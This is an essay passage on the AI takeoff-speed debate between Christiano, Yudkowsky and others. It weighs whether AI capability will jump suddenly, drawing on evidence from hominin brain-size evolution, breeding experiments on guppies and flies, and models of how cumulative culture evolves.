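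An example with invented numbers shows why it would help for generality to arrive early. Suppose a general system is worth ten times as much as a narrow one of the same quality, where quality covers speed, cost and accuracy. If generality arrives when quality is 100, the value of AI jumps from 100 to 1,000. If it arrives when quality is 2, value jumps from 2 to 20, then climbs to 1,000 as quality improves. The early jump is still tenfold, but the systems are too weak for it to matter much to the rest of the world.

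Christiano's answer depends on designers being able to trade other qualities for generality. They couldn't do this if generality needed an ingredient that nobody had found, or if it appeared only in systems that were already excellent at everything else. Christiano acknowledged that his answer raises again the question of whether an ingredient is missing, and thought this unlikely. He suspected that people could already have built universal systems in 2018, but hadn't because the systems would have been very slow and universality wasn't yet important to performance. He didn't spell out this argument, and said his case probably didn't rest on it.

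Yudkowsky called the prediction of early generality "very plausibly true". He thought people would probably build general AI long before they tried to build anything as complicated as a chimpanzee. He also granted that neither chimpanzees nor humans had been selected for generality, so we should expect generality to develop along a somewhat different curve when people aim for it.

Yudkowsky denied that smooth effects on the world follow from this. Christiano had argued that the first general minds will be less sophisticated than our ancestors' brains were, but he needed to show that AI will double the world economy over four years before anything more drastic happens. Yudkowsky saw an "immense gap" between these claims. The developers of a weak general system might give it a hundred times more computing power, and Christiano's argument gives no reason to think they would then have to wait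 five years for interesting results.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the first general systems would be weak at everything else. When our ancestors began to think deeply, they couldn't do precise arithmetic, write computer code or inspect their own memories. A machine might have all these abilities, and might master a game such as Go by playing against itself for a day. In the invented numbers above, its quality might already be 60 on many tasks when it became general, and would then leap to 600.

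I would expect the size of the jump to depend on exactly this.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that early generality doesn't guarantee smooth effects, but he doesn't estimate how powerful the first general systems would be or how quickly their developers could improve them. Christiano's answer works well if those systems are slow, expensive and clumsy, but badly if they are already powerful.

### Does aiming at something make cliffs more likely?

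*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that direct optimization might make sudden changes more common. Evolution and gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, both try small changes and move in whichever direction brings the most improvement. Following the steepest path is more likely to lead to a sudden jump than moving in a random direction. Researchers who understand what they are optimizing may also be able to skip the small steps and make a large leap on purpose.

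The mathematics gives this some support. For a trait that selection favours directly, log fitness rises by Gβ² per generation, so where the slope β is ten times steeper, fitness improves a hundred times faster. A population under direct selection therefore moves quickly through the steep parts of the landscape. In the threshold example, too, the population crosses ten times faster under high pressure than under low.

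But direct optimization also avoids the backlog of unused improvements that Christiano blames for the human leap. It may therefore find more large gains while leaving fewer to be made all at once. Which effect is larger depends on the landscape, and *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* accepts that cases can be constructed either way. For example, a direct search can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, and optimizing for something else for a while may free it.

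The same post argues that because evolution moves in small steps, the rapid rise of human ability must mean that some small steps produce large gains, which is weak evidence for jumps in AI. A reply in the comments points out that this doesn't follow if selection began to favour general intelligence only very late. Progress could then have been continuous from that point on, and fast only compared with the hundreds of millions of years before it.

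## How strongly did selection favour intelligence in the human line?

Christiano's explanation of the human leap requires that selection for the relevant abilities was weak for most of our ancestors' history. "Weak" could mean three things, with different consequences.

A *small gradient* means that intelligence has only a small benefit, so cleverer animals leave slightly more offspring. *No direct selection* means that intelligence does not itself affect fitness and changes only because it is genetically correlated with a trait that does. *Offsetting costs* means that intelligence brings large benefits, but the brain tissue and learning time it needs reduce fitness by nearly as much.

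A small benefit from intelligence can leave the same fossil record as a large benefit that is mostly offset by the burden of supporting a brain. Suppose that in one species a unit of extra intelligence increases an animal's number of offspring by 0.01% and has no drawbacks, while in another the benefits add 3.01% and the burden subtracts 3%. The net selection gradient is 0.0001 in both, so intelligence evolves equally slowly. If food then becomes easier to find and the burden halves, nothing changes in the first species, but the gradient in the second rises to 0.0151, about 150 times its old value. Offsetting drawbacks can therefore produce the kind of late burst that Christiano describes, even in animals that had always benefited from intelligence.

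### How fast brains grew

Hominins are the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossil hominins covering 3.19 million years. Gingerich expressed braincase volume in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is about 10% of brain size, as it is among people today. A single line through the whole series rises by roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per 25-year generation, or 13.3 standard deviations over 127,600 generations.

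Very little selection is enough to produce this growth. If the heritability of brain size was 0.4, the breeder's equation implies that parents' brains needed to be only 0.00026 standard deviations larger than average, which in a modern brain is about a thirtieth of a gram. Someone with a brain one standard deviation above average would leave about 0.026% more offspring than average. Brains would grow just as fast if the only selection were that the smallest-brained individual in every 15,000 died before breeding. The heritability is a guess, but halving it would only double the selection required.

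Chance alone probably couldn't have increased brain size this much. Traits also change at random because luck affects which genes get passed on, a process called genetic drift. The typical change is √(G × t / N), where G is the additive genetic variance, t the number of generations and N the number of breeding individuals. With G at 0.4 and 10,000 breeders, drift would typically change brain size by about 2.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations. For the typical change to reach 13.3 standard deviations, the population would have had to stay below 300 breeders for three million years. So something was probably pushing brain size upwards, even if only weakly.

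Selection may not have been gentle in any particular generation. Gingerich also compared every pair of dated samples and extrapolated to the change in a single generation, which came to 0.15 standard deviations. That is over a thousand times the long-run rate and almost exactly the median from 814 measurements in modern field studies. If that is right, brain size fluctuated constantly and most of the changes cancelled out.

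The larger figure may be too high. The 233 specimens come from 98 dates, so each date has only two or three on average, and ordinary differences between individuals can look like evolution. When Gingerich groups the specimens into periods of 100,000 years, the estimate drops to 0.009, and smoothing the series lowers it to 0.003. We can get a fair idea of net selection over long periods from the fossils, but we can't tell a small gradient from large advantages and disadvantages that nearly cancelled.

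### Whether the pressure rose

Gingerich's 100,000-year periods fall into four phases. Brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. If all the growth happened in the two growing phases, brain size grew by about 0.00028 standard deviations per generation during them. That is close to the fast rate in the invented example of cultural skill, where the gradient suddenly rose tenfold.

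The boundaries between these phases are blurred, and the result depends on the length of the periods. With periods of 50,000 years, random change could explain the growing phases. Gingerich also found no simple explanation for the turning points in the records of climate, other animals or hominin behaviour, so if selection pressure did switch on and off, the cause is unknown.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* presents a smoother history based on 285 measurements of braincase volume. The authors ran their analyses 1,000 times with different plausible family trees, dates and species labels, because experts disagree about all three. They found that the accelerating growth in relative brain size took place within species, at rates that differed between species and were highest in Neanderthals. They conclude that the growth doesn't fit a single, constant,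 low-level selection pressure. Their estimates of relative brain size are less precise than the number of fossils suggests, because 184 of the 285 specimens had no body-mass estimate of their own and the authors had to draw plausible values at random.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes this sort of gradual growth. It describes an increase from about 350 to 1,499 millilitres over seven million years, with brain size repeatedly ceasing to grow, sometimes across the whole Old World. But both accounts fit badly with steady selection for larger brains throughout, which is the point that matters for Christiano.

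The acceleration is harder to interpret. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* points out that the acceleration fits a feedback loop in which larger brains and, for example, social life or technology each make the other more valuable, much as Yudkowsky suggested in 2013. Such a loop helps Christiano's argument less than an outside change in selection pressure would, because it means that intelligence became more useful as it increased, and the same could happen with AI.

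The human branch is unusual. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* estimates that our brains are 238% larger than expected for a primate with our body mass and place in the family tree, or about 3.4 times the expected size. It also finds that the increase accelerated. Whatever favoured larger brains in our ancestors had much less effect on other primates.

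Selection did not favour large brains in every hominin. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived roughly 100,000 to 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 cubic centimetres, similar to an ape's, yet it made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Gingerich leaves both species out of the series because they are so different from the line that led to us.

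As those tools suggest, brain size is a poor measure of ability. In an online discussion with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has considered brain evolution as evidence about AI, puts the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability in living people at about 0.3 to 0.4. The genetic correlation in one study was 0.24, so brain size accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on ability. Shulman suggests that other influences might include curiosity, attention to abstract things and the length of childhood. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), he compares a larger brain to a bigger AI model, and a longer childhood to longer training.

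Selection could therefore have improved our ancestors' minds during the long periods when their skulls stayed the same size. It could also have enlarged their brains for reasons that had little to do with science or culture.

### Larger brains without direct selection

In González-Forero's model, brains double in size although selection acts directly only on egg follicles. The details of the model suggest that natural selection did favour intelligence, even though this result seems at first to suggest that it did not.

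Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her follicles and the rest of her body. Her brain uses some of its share to learn and remember skills. These skills help her get more energy from her surroundings, and she can use that energy to grow more follicles later in life. This produces the genetic covariance between brains and follicles.

"No direct selection" here means that a larger brain would not lead to more offspring if the number of follicles stayed the same. Similarly, a model in which a wolf's fertility depended only on its fat reserves would show direct selection only for fat, even though long legs would help the wolf catch deer, get fat and have more cubs.

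González-Forero also calculates *total selection*, which includes effects that pass through other traits. By this measure, selection typically favours larger brains early in the simulation and slightly disfavours them by the time brains reach modern size. So the simulated brains are useful for most of the period in which they grow.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) acknowledge in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that the absence of direct selection follows from the model's assumptions about survival and fertility. They call the point "perhaps trivial in hindsight". The model also includes only females, which reproduce by cloning themselves.

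The model has mixed results when compared with the fossils. It comes close to the adult brain and body sizes of six species of *Homo*, and it correctly predicts that larger-brained species take longer to grow their brains. But the modellers chose some of its 26 parameters to fit the data, including the three that determine how females divide their time between different kinds of challenge. They chose the values of these three that best reproduced the adult sizes, so the close match on adult sizes isn't very impressive.

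The simulated path to those sizes is less convincing. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling. Simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *habilis*-like start, but fossils show that size only from about 600,000 years ago, more than two million years after *Homo* first appeared. If the simulated ancestors have small bodies, their brains can also shrink to nothing.

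An earlier study that González-Forero discusses reached the opposite conclusion, that direct selection for brain size must have driven the brain's growth from *Australopithecus afarensis* to us, on the assumption that selection on other traits was irrelevant. Both results therefore depend heavily on which traits the researchers allowed selection to act on. The Konrad Lorenz Institute, where González-Forero now works, says that confirming the by-product account would at least require comparing it with models that include selection for cognition.

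### The price of a large brain

The brain's high energy use is a strong argument that something must have favoured larger brains. In González-Forero's model, which takes its figures for energy use from measurements, a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. A 1.3-kilogram brain therefore uses about 219 megajoules a year more than a 0.6-kilogram one, or more than 140 extra kilocalories a day. A forager whose larger brain brought no benefit would have had less energy for growing, surviving and raising children, so her smaller-brained neighbours should have left more descendants.

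Barbara Finlay and her colleagues also suggested, for other reasons, that the human brain might be a by-product. Critics similarly objected that a complex organ that uses so much energy was very unlikely to arise that way. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles reply that their model shows this intuition is wrong.

The critics are right on the relevant point. The model shows that a brain can grow without *directly* adding offspring, but in the model the brain's skills must still bring in enough extra food to supply the energy it uses. Otherwise, that energy would be taken from reproduction.

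The growth of the human brain is therefore good evidence that intelligence, or something closely connected with it, brought our ancestors considerable benefits, but it isn't evidence that those benefits greatly outweighed the drawbacks. The average rate of growth suggests that, for most of the time, the benefits outweighed the drawbacks only very slightly.

### Breeding for brains and learning

Nobody can measure the drawbacks extra intelligence would have had for an early hominin, but biologists can breed living animals for larger brains or better learning and observe the effects.

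Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for brain size relative to body length. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that they set up three separate stocks from the descendants of wild fish from Trinidad, then bred one line for larger brains and one for smaller brains from each stock. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the lines differed in brain size by 9% after only two generations. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4% in brain size and 11.9% in the number of neurons.

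If the two lines moved apart equally, each changed by a little over 2% per generation at first, about two thousand times as fast as hominin brains grew on average. The fish didn't need new mutations, because the population already had the genetic variation.

It is less clear how much cleverer the fish became. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report that large-brained females did better on a learning task, and defend their interpretation of this result against criticism from Healy and Rowe. Researchers later tested 96 females from the seventh generation on a task in which the rewarded choice kept switching. Brain size didn't predict how the fish went about learning it.

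The drawbacks of larger brains appeared quickly. Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost* that the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Kotrschal (2015) found that large-brained females also grew more slowly for their first ten weeks. Large brains may have advantages outside the laboratory, since in another experiment brain size affected whether females survived among predators (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*).

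The specific drawbacks found in guppies may not apply to humans. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello helped develop the idea that our ancestors' guts shrank to make larger brains possible. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she is wary of extending the result beyond guppies and would like similar experiments on mammals such as mice. Wilcox adds in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons between primate species don't support a trade-off between guts and brains.

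Biologists can select fruit flies directly for their ability to learn. In an experiment published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki gave flies two kinds of food, one of which contained bitter quinine. Hours later they offered the same foods without the quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the food that had never been bitter, so flies that remembered what to avoid left more descendants. The flies became markedly better at the task from about the fifteenth generation, and the experiment ran for 51 generations.

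Better learning has drawbacks in flies too. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies from long-lived lines were almost 40% worse at learning when young, and concluded that learning and long life trade off in both directions. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason flies haven't used up their potential to evolve better learning.

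The drawbacks of learning quickly can be hard to detect. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers had bred to learn quickly. These wasps lived as long as ordinary ones and had about as much fat and as many eggs. But when the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the wasps' ability gradually fell back to its old level, which the researchers took as a sign of a small drawback that their measurements had missed.

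There is also some evidence that flies normally benefit from learning. Zimmer (2014) describes an experiment in which Kawecki and Brian Hollis forced male flies into monogamy. Male flies usually fight off rivals and choose among females. After a few dozen generations without this competition, the flies were worse at learning. This would make sense if competition for mates had been keeping their learning ability up.

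*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why a trait such as learning might stay at a moderate level: improvement brings no benefit, there is too little of the right kind of genetic variation, or the disadvantages of improvement outweigh its benefits. A lack of variation probably does not explain the guppies and flies, because they responded so quickly to breeding. The monogamous flies are evidence against the idea that learning brings no benefit. The disadvantages of improvement are the best remaining explanation, though the reasons may differ between species.

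So natural selection does leave improvements unused, and people who want them can sometimes get them within a few generations. This supports Christiano's argument. But natural selection could have produced the larger guppy brain, because wild guppies already had the genes for it. They were probably better off with smaller brains.

The experiments also produced fairly small improvements. The guppies' brains became 15% larger, and none of the animals changed nearly as much as the human line did between chimpanzee and human. We can't tell from these experiments whether large improvements were also available, but unused, in our ancestors.

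### Hands and grass

If the drawbacks of intelligence usually limit how much of it evolves, the balance of benefits and drawbacks must have been different for our ancestors. Shulman explains this difference by arguing that intelligence is more useful in some ways of life than in others.

Shulman starts with human jobs, citing figures that put the correlation between IQ and success at work at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, about 0.4 for simpler jobs, and about 0.2 for repetitive manual labour. The correlation between intelligence and success should be lower still for animals that have no hands, or that live on thinly spread food as grazers and baleen whales do, because they have fewer ways to use intelligence. Shulman estimates that if the correlation for elephants or orcas is 0.1 or 0.05, the fitness benefit of intelligence is four to ten times smaller for them than for us.

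These animal figures are guesses, and success at work is a loose stand-in for leaving offspring. But the reasoning fits the Lande equation well. The selection gradient on intelligence is steeper for an animal that can turn a good idea into a tool or a trap than for one that can't, even if their brains are equally easy to improve.

Shulman himself raises the difficulty that elephants and orcas should be able to support a large brain more easily than humans, since elephants weigh about 40 times as much as we do and orcas over 60 times as much. Energy use rises more slowly than weight, roughly as its three-quarter power, but an elephant would still use about 16 times as much energy as a human and an orca about 22 times. The same brain would therefore use a much smaller share of their energy than of ours. This could make up for a return four to ten times smaller, so it is puzzling that they didn't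 evolve more intelligence.

Part of the answer may be that primates fit more neurons into a given mass of brain tissue. In rodents, brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, while in primates the power is about 1.1. A rodent lineage that evolved ten times as many neurons would need a brain about 40 times heavier, but a primate lineage would need a brain only about 13 times heavier. Elephants have three times as many neurons as we do, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that does much of the fine control of movement. Shulman suspects that elephants need so many there to control their trunks.

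On this account, our ancestors were lucky to have hands, which made intelligence more useful, and a primate brain, which meant intelligence took fewer resources. Shulman says the explanations he looked into "still are not fully satisfying".

He also notes that where intelligence brings little benefit, natural selection is slower to remove mutations that damage it. A species could carry many such mutations for a long time. If its way of life then changed and intelligence became more useful, selection could raise intelligence quickly just by removing them, without the brain evolving anything new. This would add to the late burst that Christiano's argument predicts, though nobody has shown that it happened in our ancestors.

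### What Christiano's argument needs

Christiano's argument requires the net selection gradient on science, technology and culture to have been small for a long time and then to have risen. The gradient could have been small because the benefits were small or because disadvantages offset them, and experiments on living animals mostly point to disadvantages. The argument doesn't depend on brains having grown without direct selection, which González-Forero's model can't establish because it builds that result into its assumptions.

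The reason our ancestors lacked a useful ability affects what we can conclude about AI. If they lacked it because it would have taken another 140 kilocalories a day, an engineer could easily supply that energy from a power socket. But some abilities may be difficult for any mind to develop, perhaps because they take an enormous amount of computation or years of learning. Engineers would face the same difficulty, so natural selection's failure to develop those abilities wouldn't mean that engineers could easily add them.

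The claim that evolution wasn't selecting for intelligence is also too strong for our own genus. It fits our ancestors between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago much better, since their brains hardly grew. After that, selection seems to have favoured larger brains for at least a million years in total, and those brains used so much energy that they must have been useful.

Finding food and outwitting rivals could account for larger brains, and neither is the same as building up knowledge over generations. But if larger brains evolved largely because they helped our ancestors learn from one another, then selection was favouring an ability that culture depends on long before farming began, and Christiano would have a harder time explaining why civilization came so late and so suddenly.

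## If culture was so valuable, why did selection not produce it sooner?

People can make steel and antibiotics because each generation builds on what earlier ones learned. This process, called *cumulative culture*, also lets people with much the same brains live in both the Kalahari and the Arctic. Christiano argues that natural selection neglected it because selection cannot look ahead, and because it acts on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. Models of how learning evolves support the first reason better than the second.

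### The start-up problem

Many animals learn from one another. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) cites a review that lists 97 examples of socially learned feeding habits, in animals from baboons to fish. But animals could have learned most of what they learn this way alone. Young rats, for example, come to like foods that they smell on other rats' fur, but no rat learns a technique that a single rat couldn't have invented.

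Boyd and Richerson use stone tools to explain why improvements accumulate only if others can learn them by watching. Suppose an early hominin occasionally learns to strike sharp flakes off a stone. Companions who spend time near the same stones may discover the trick too, so the habit can last in the group for generations. But if one of them finds a better way to strike, the improvement is lost when its inventor dies, because the others each have to work out the technique for themselves.

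Learning by watching seems to require special mental equipment. Cebus monkeys are clever, sociable and good with tools, but laboratory evidence suggests that they don't learn this way. Such equipment has drawbacks, and whether its benefits outweigh them depends on how much there is to copy.

In the simpler of Boyd and Richerson's two models, a skill adds *D* to an animal's fitness. An animal that learns alone acquires the skill with probability δ. In each generation there is a chance γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. A copier looks at a member of the previous generation and copies the skill if that animal has it, and otherwise tries to learn alone. If copying takes as much effort as learning alone, the first copier in a population gains, before we subtract the cost of the equipment,

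δ × (1 − γ) × (1 − δ) × *D*

A copier benefits if the animal it watches has the skill (probability δ), the skill still works (probability 1 − γ), and the copier would have failed to learn it alone (probability 1 − δ). Its expected gain is therefore proportional to δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ). Once everyone copies, the gain is this same amount divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ.

Suppose δ is 5% and γ is 1%. The first copier gains 4.7% of the skill's value, but a copier among copiers gains 79%, because about 84% of the animals around it have the skill. If the equipment for copying reduced fitness by 10% of the skill's value, selection would keep it in a population that already had it but remove it from one where it was new. The gap is much smaller for easy skills. If half of all animals can learn the skill alone, copying is worth only about twice as much when everyone does it.

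In Boyd and Richerson's other model, techniques can improve over time. Each animal closes a small part of the distance between its starting point and the best possible technique. If that part is 5%, animals that never copy always end up 5% of the way there. The first copier starts from 5% and reaches 9.75%. A population that copied for 50 generations would get 92% of the way, but natural selection can act only on the first copier's small gain. Boyd and Richerson call this an "adaptive valley" that a species has to cross before it gets the large benefits.

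This is Christiano's point about foresight in mathematical form. The valley appears in both models even though teachers in them give up nothing to pass on knowledge.

Boyd and Richerson suspect that our ancestors crossed the valley through a side effect. The ability to understand what others believe and want might have evolved because it helped individuals predict their companions' behaviour. They could then also have used it to make sense of what a skilled toolmaker was doing.

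AI developers don't face this valley in the same form, because people have already written down a great deal of what they know. An AI that gets slightly better at learning from text can start learning from all of it immediately. Christiano's argument depends on culture having come late for a reason that doesn't apply to AI, and if the start-up problem is why culture came so late, that condition is met.

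### Later models of the valley

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated animals whose brains, knowledge and reliance on social learning evolved together. They counted culture as cumulative if a typical individual had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone. When all the animals began as social learners, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions as long as copying was more than about 85% accurate, but when they began as solitary learners, copying had to be nearly perfect. They acknowledge that they biased the model against social learning, so the real barrier to cumulative culture may be lower.

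These simulations also give some support to Christiano's point about individuals. When knowledgeable animals had a large advantage in reproduction, selection favoured big-brained animals that learned alone, because there was little knowledge to copy. Cumulative culture evolved most often when that advantage was slight.

*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020) describes a way around the valley. Copying can spare an animal the time and danger of learning alone, even if it is the first to copy. Boyd and Richerson had allowed for this exception, and Montrey and Shultz worked out when it applies. Suppose that learning each part of a technique alone reduces fitness by 3 units, copying each part reduces it by 1, and growing the brain tissue needed for accurate copying reduces it by 20. An accurate copier loses 2 fewer units per part, so it comes out ahead if the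 technique has more than ten parts. Accurate copying can then spread through the whole population, because in this model its advantage doesn't depend on how many others copy.

Montrey and Shultz suggest that early hominins, unlike other animals, had techniques complicated enough to pass this threshold. The earliest stone tools fit this account fairly well. Toolmakers seem to have preserved their techniques, or lost and reinvented them, for a very long time without improving them much.

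The result can support either side of the takeoff debate. If techniques became more complicated for some other reason, the selection pressure on accurate copying would have changed from negative to positive, as Christiano's argument requires. But the result also means accurate copying wasn't worth having until other abilities had developed, so something similar could happen in AI.

The start-up problem remains when copying demands more of the learner than learning alone. Pérez Velilla and Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, model learners who use signs of group identity to choose whom to copy. Suppose that copying a random person is worse than learning alone by 3 units, and choosing well recovers 1 of them. By their formula, social learning then spreads only if more than half of all learning is already social. Below that level, the population goes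 back to learning alone. So the start-up problem depends heavily on whether watching a toolmaker demanded less of our ancestors than experimenting with stones, and the answer may have differed from one skill to another.

A species may also need different habits to start a culture than to benefit from a rich one. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a computer tournament between learning strategies. While behaviour was still improving, the best strategies refined their knowledge only under certain conditions. Once behaviour was highly refined, strategies that only copied did well.

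### How much accurate copying matters

Ngo also takes seriously the possibility that other animals lack culture because it isn't very useful until a species has good enough general and social abilities. The main reason to think so is the effect of copying errors.

If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and then passes it to one other learner, the expected number of individuals in the chain, including the one who started it, is 1/(1 − *p*).

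| Chance that each copy succeeds | Expected length of the chain | Chance that the skill survives 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 20 | 8% |
| 99% | 100 | 61% |

Going from 90% to 95% adds 10 individuals to the chain, while the smaller step from 95% to 99% adds 80. A skill has to last long enough for somebody to improve it or combine it with another. A species whose memory and attention improved steadily might therefore have almost no cumulative culture for a long time, and then a lot of it.

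This formula alone doesn't produce a threshold, since halving the error rate always doubles the length of the chain. A threshold appears if each skilled individual can have several learners. Suppose an average of 1.1 others try to learn from each one. At 90% accuracy, each skilled individual passes the skill to 0.99 others on average, so the skill slowly dies out. At 95%, the average is 1.045, and the skill spreads. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile follows the same arithmetic. Larger groups can have the same effect as better copying, since with 1.2 learners each, 90% accuracy is enough for the skill to spread. Ngo mentions this possibility, citing Robin Dunbar's suggestion that human brains grew to handle larger groups.

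In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) used computer simulations and found a threshold in how often a group can lose cultural traits and still develop cumulative culture. Each simulated group began with two simple traits and went through 5,000 events. In each event, the group invented a trait, combined two, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss represented poor copying. Cumulative culture didn't develop when losses made up more than half of the events, developed to a limited extent at one half, and was far richer at 40%. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in their overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combination.

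The position of this threshold is not very informative, because each event adds or removes about one trait, so the group's stock must shrink if 60% of events are losses. If 40% are losses, it grows by about one trait every five events, or roughly 1,000 over the whole run. Lewis and Laland also let the rates vary independently and again found that loss mattered most. The more important question is whether small improvements in copying could have carried a real species past such a threshold, and they note that nobody had measured how accurately different species copy.

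Cumulative culture may not even require accurate copying. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that some researchers doubt it does. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which homing pigeons found more efficient routes over several generations of newcomers, without copying know-how from one another.

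A commenter on Ngo's post raised a different difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so even if each skill has its own threshold, a species may pass these thresholds at different times. The number of skills it can keep would then grow gradually.

Suppose, for example, that a skill has several steps, that a learner has to copy every step correctly, and that each skilled person again has 1.1 learners. A one-step skill lasts if learners copy that step with about 91% accuracy. A ten-step skill needs just over 99% accuracy per step, and a fifty-step skill needs 99.8%. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that accuracy probably matters more for cumulative culture, where some skills are prerequisites for others. If house-building depends on a dozen simpler skills, it can't begin until all of them last.

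A simulation supports the idea that copying needs other abilities first, though it found no sharp threshold. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, placed one social learner among 100 solitary foragers who had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and varied how many of a mushroom's features they could take in. When they could take in very few, the social learner gained little, because the other foragers knew almost nothing. Its advantage was largest when they could take in a moderate number, and shrank again when everyone could learn well alone.

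Boyd and Richerson's formula has the same shape. If learning costs are equal, the first copier's gain is proportional to δ(1 − δ), where δ is the share of animals that can learn the skill alone. This product is 0.0475 when 5% can, 0.25 when half can, and 0.0475 again when 95% can. A species of poor learners has little worth copying, so the start-up problem and the need for other abilities are partly the same problem.

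### Ngo's three explanations

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides the skills behind human intelligence into general ones such as memory and abstraction, social ones such as reading emotions, and cultural ones such as language, imitation and teaching. Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. Ngo considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced cultural skills, and roughly estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

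| Explanation | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills aren't very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% | AI could improve suddenly once other abilities are good enough |
| Natural selection doesn't directly favour cultural skills in such species | 45% | Developers who aim at useful abilities may avoid a jump |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% | Developers may add important skills rapidly once the prerequisites are in place |

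Christiano's argument best fits the explanation that direct selection was lacking. Ngo considers this the most likely of the three explanations, but gives the other two a combined probability of 55%.

Ngo's argument starts from the fact that culture takes more than one participant. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener. Even when there is a listener, the speaker may lie, or the listener may learn something valuable and never return the favour. These problems could have weakened selection for cultural skills even if those skills would have greatly benefited whole groups.

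But many forms of altruism have evolved despite similar problems, for example by starting among close relatives and then spreading. Ngo notes that Laland, in the book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*, suggests that language began among relatives too. Chimpanzees and other animals behave altruistically, so if early culture would have been even more useful to them, it is hard to see why it never emerged.

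I think this objection works well against Christiano's claim that individuals barely benefit from passing on knowledge. A mother who teaches her child a useful skill can expect more grandchildren, which increases her own fitness. The objection works less well against his point about foresight. Sharing food with a relative helps immediately, but the benefit of teaching depends on how much the teacher knows. A chimpanzee mother who taught eagerly would mostly pass on things her child could have worked out alone.

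Ngo thinks a lack of direct selection is highly probable despite the objection, because it seems plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. That is only one or two hundred generations, so this reasoning assumes culture would respond to selection about as readily as brain size did in the guppies.

Experiments on living animals bear mainly on whether cultural skills are too complex for other animals. Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released food if they fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned to open the box after watching skilled chimpanzees do it at least nine times. *Bumblebees socially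 learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports that bees also learned to open a two-step puzzle box from trained demonstrators.

So an animal doesn't need anything like a human mind to learn a skill it couldn't invent. This weakens the view that culture is too complex for other species, at least for simple copying. Language could still be too complex for them. In both experiments, people supplied the first skilled animals, and the others could copy once there was something worth copying. We would expect this result if the start-up problem had held them back.

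But the chimpanzees were not good at it. One of them, Renate, watched 406 successful attempts and never solved the box. We would expect this if culture required better general abilities first, so we can't tell from these experiments whether culture would have been useful to chimpanzees all along.

### Was it an oversight?

In the comments on Ngo's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to calling the late arrival of culture an evolutionary "oversight", since natural selection was never selecting for culture. He thought the word "useful" was causing confusion, because early culture might be useful for building a civilization without helping an individual to reproduce. He asked Ngo whether a particular monkey with a mutation that gave it a little culture would have more children.

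Ngo replied that culture eventually helps fitness enormously, so we can say either that evolution wasn't optimizing for culture or that it was optimizing for fitness badly. Christiano's post contains both descriptions. Shah agreed that neither is wrong, but thought that calling evolution a bad optimizer wrongly suggests that people and evolution are comparable long-term planners. He added that people could be as poor at optimizing as evolution and still make smooth progress, as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

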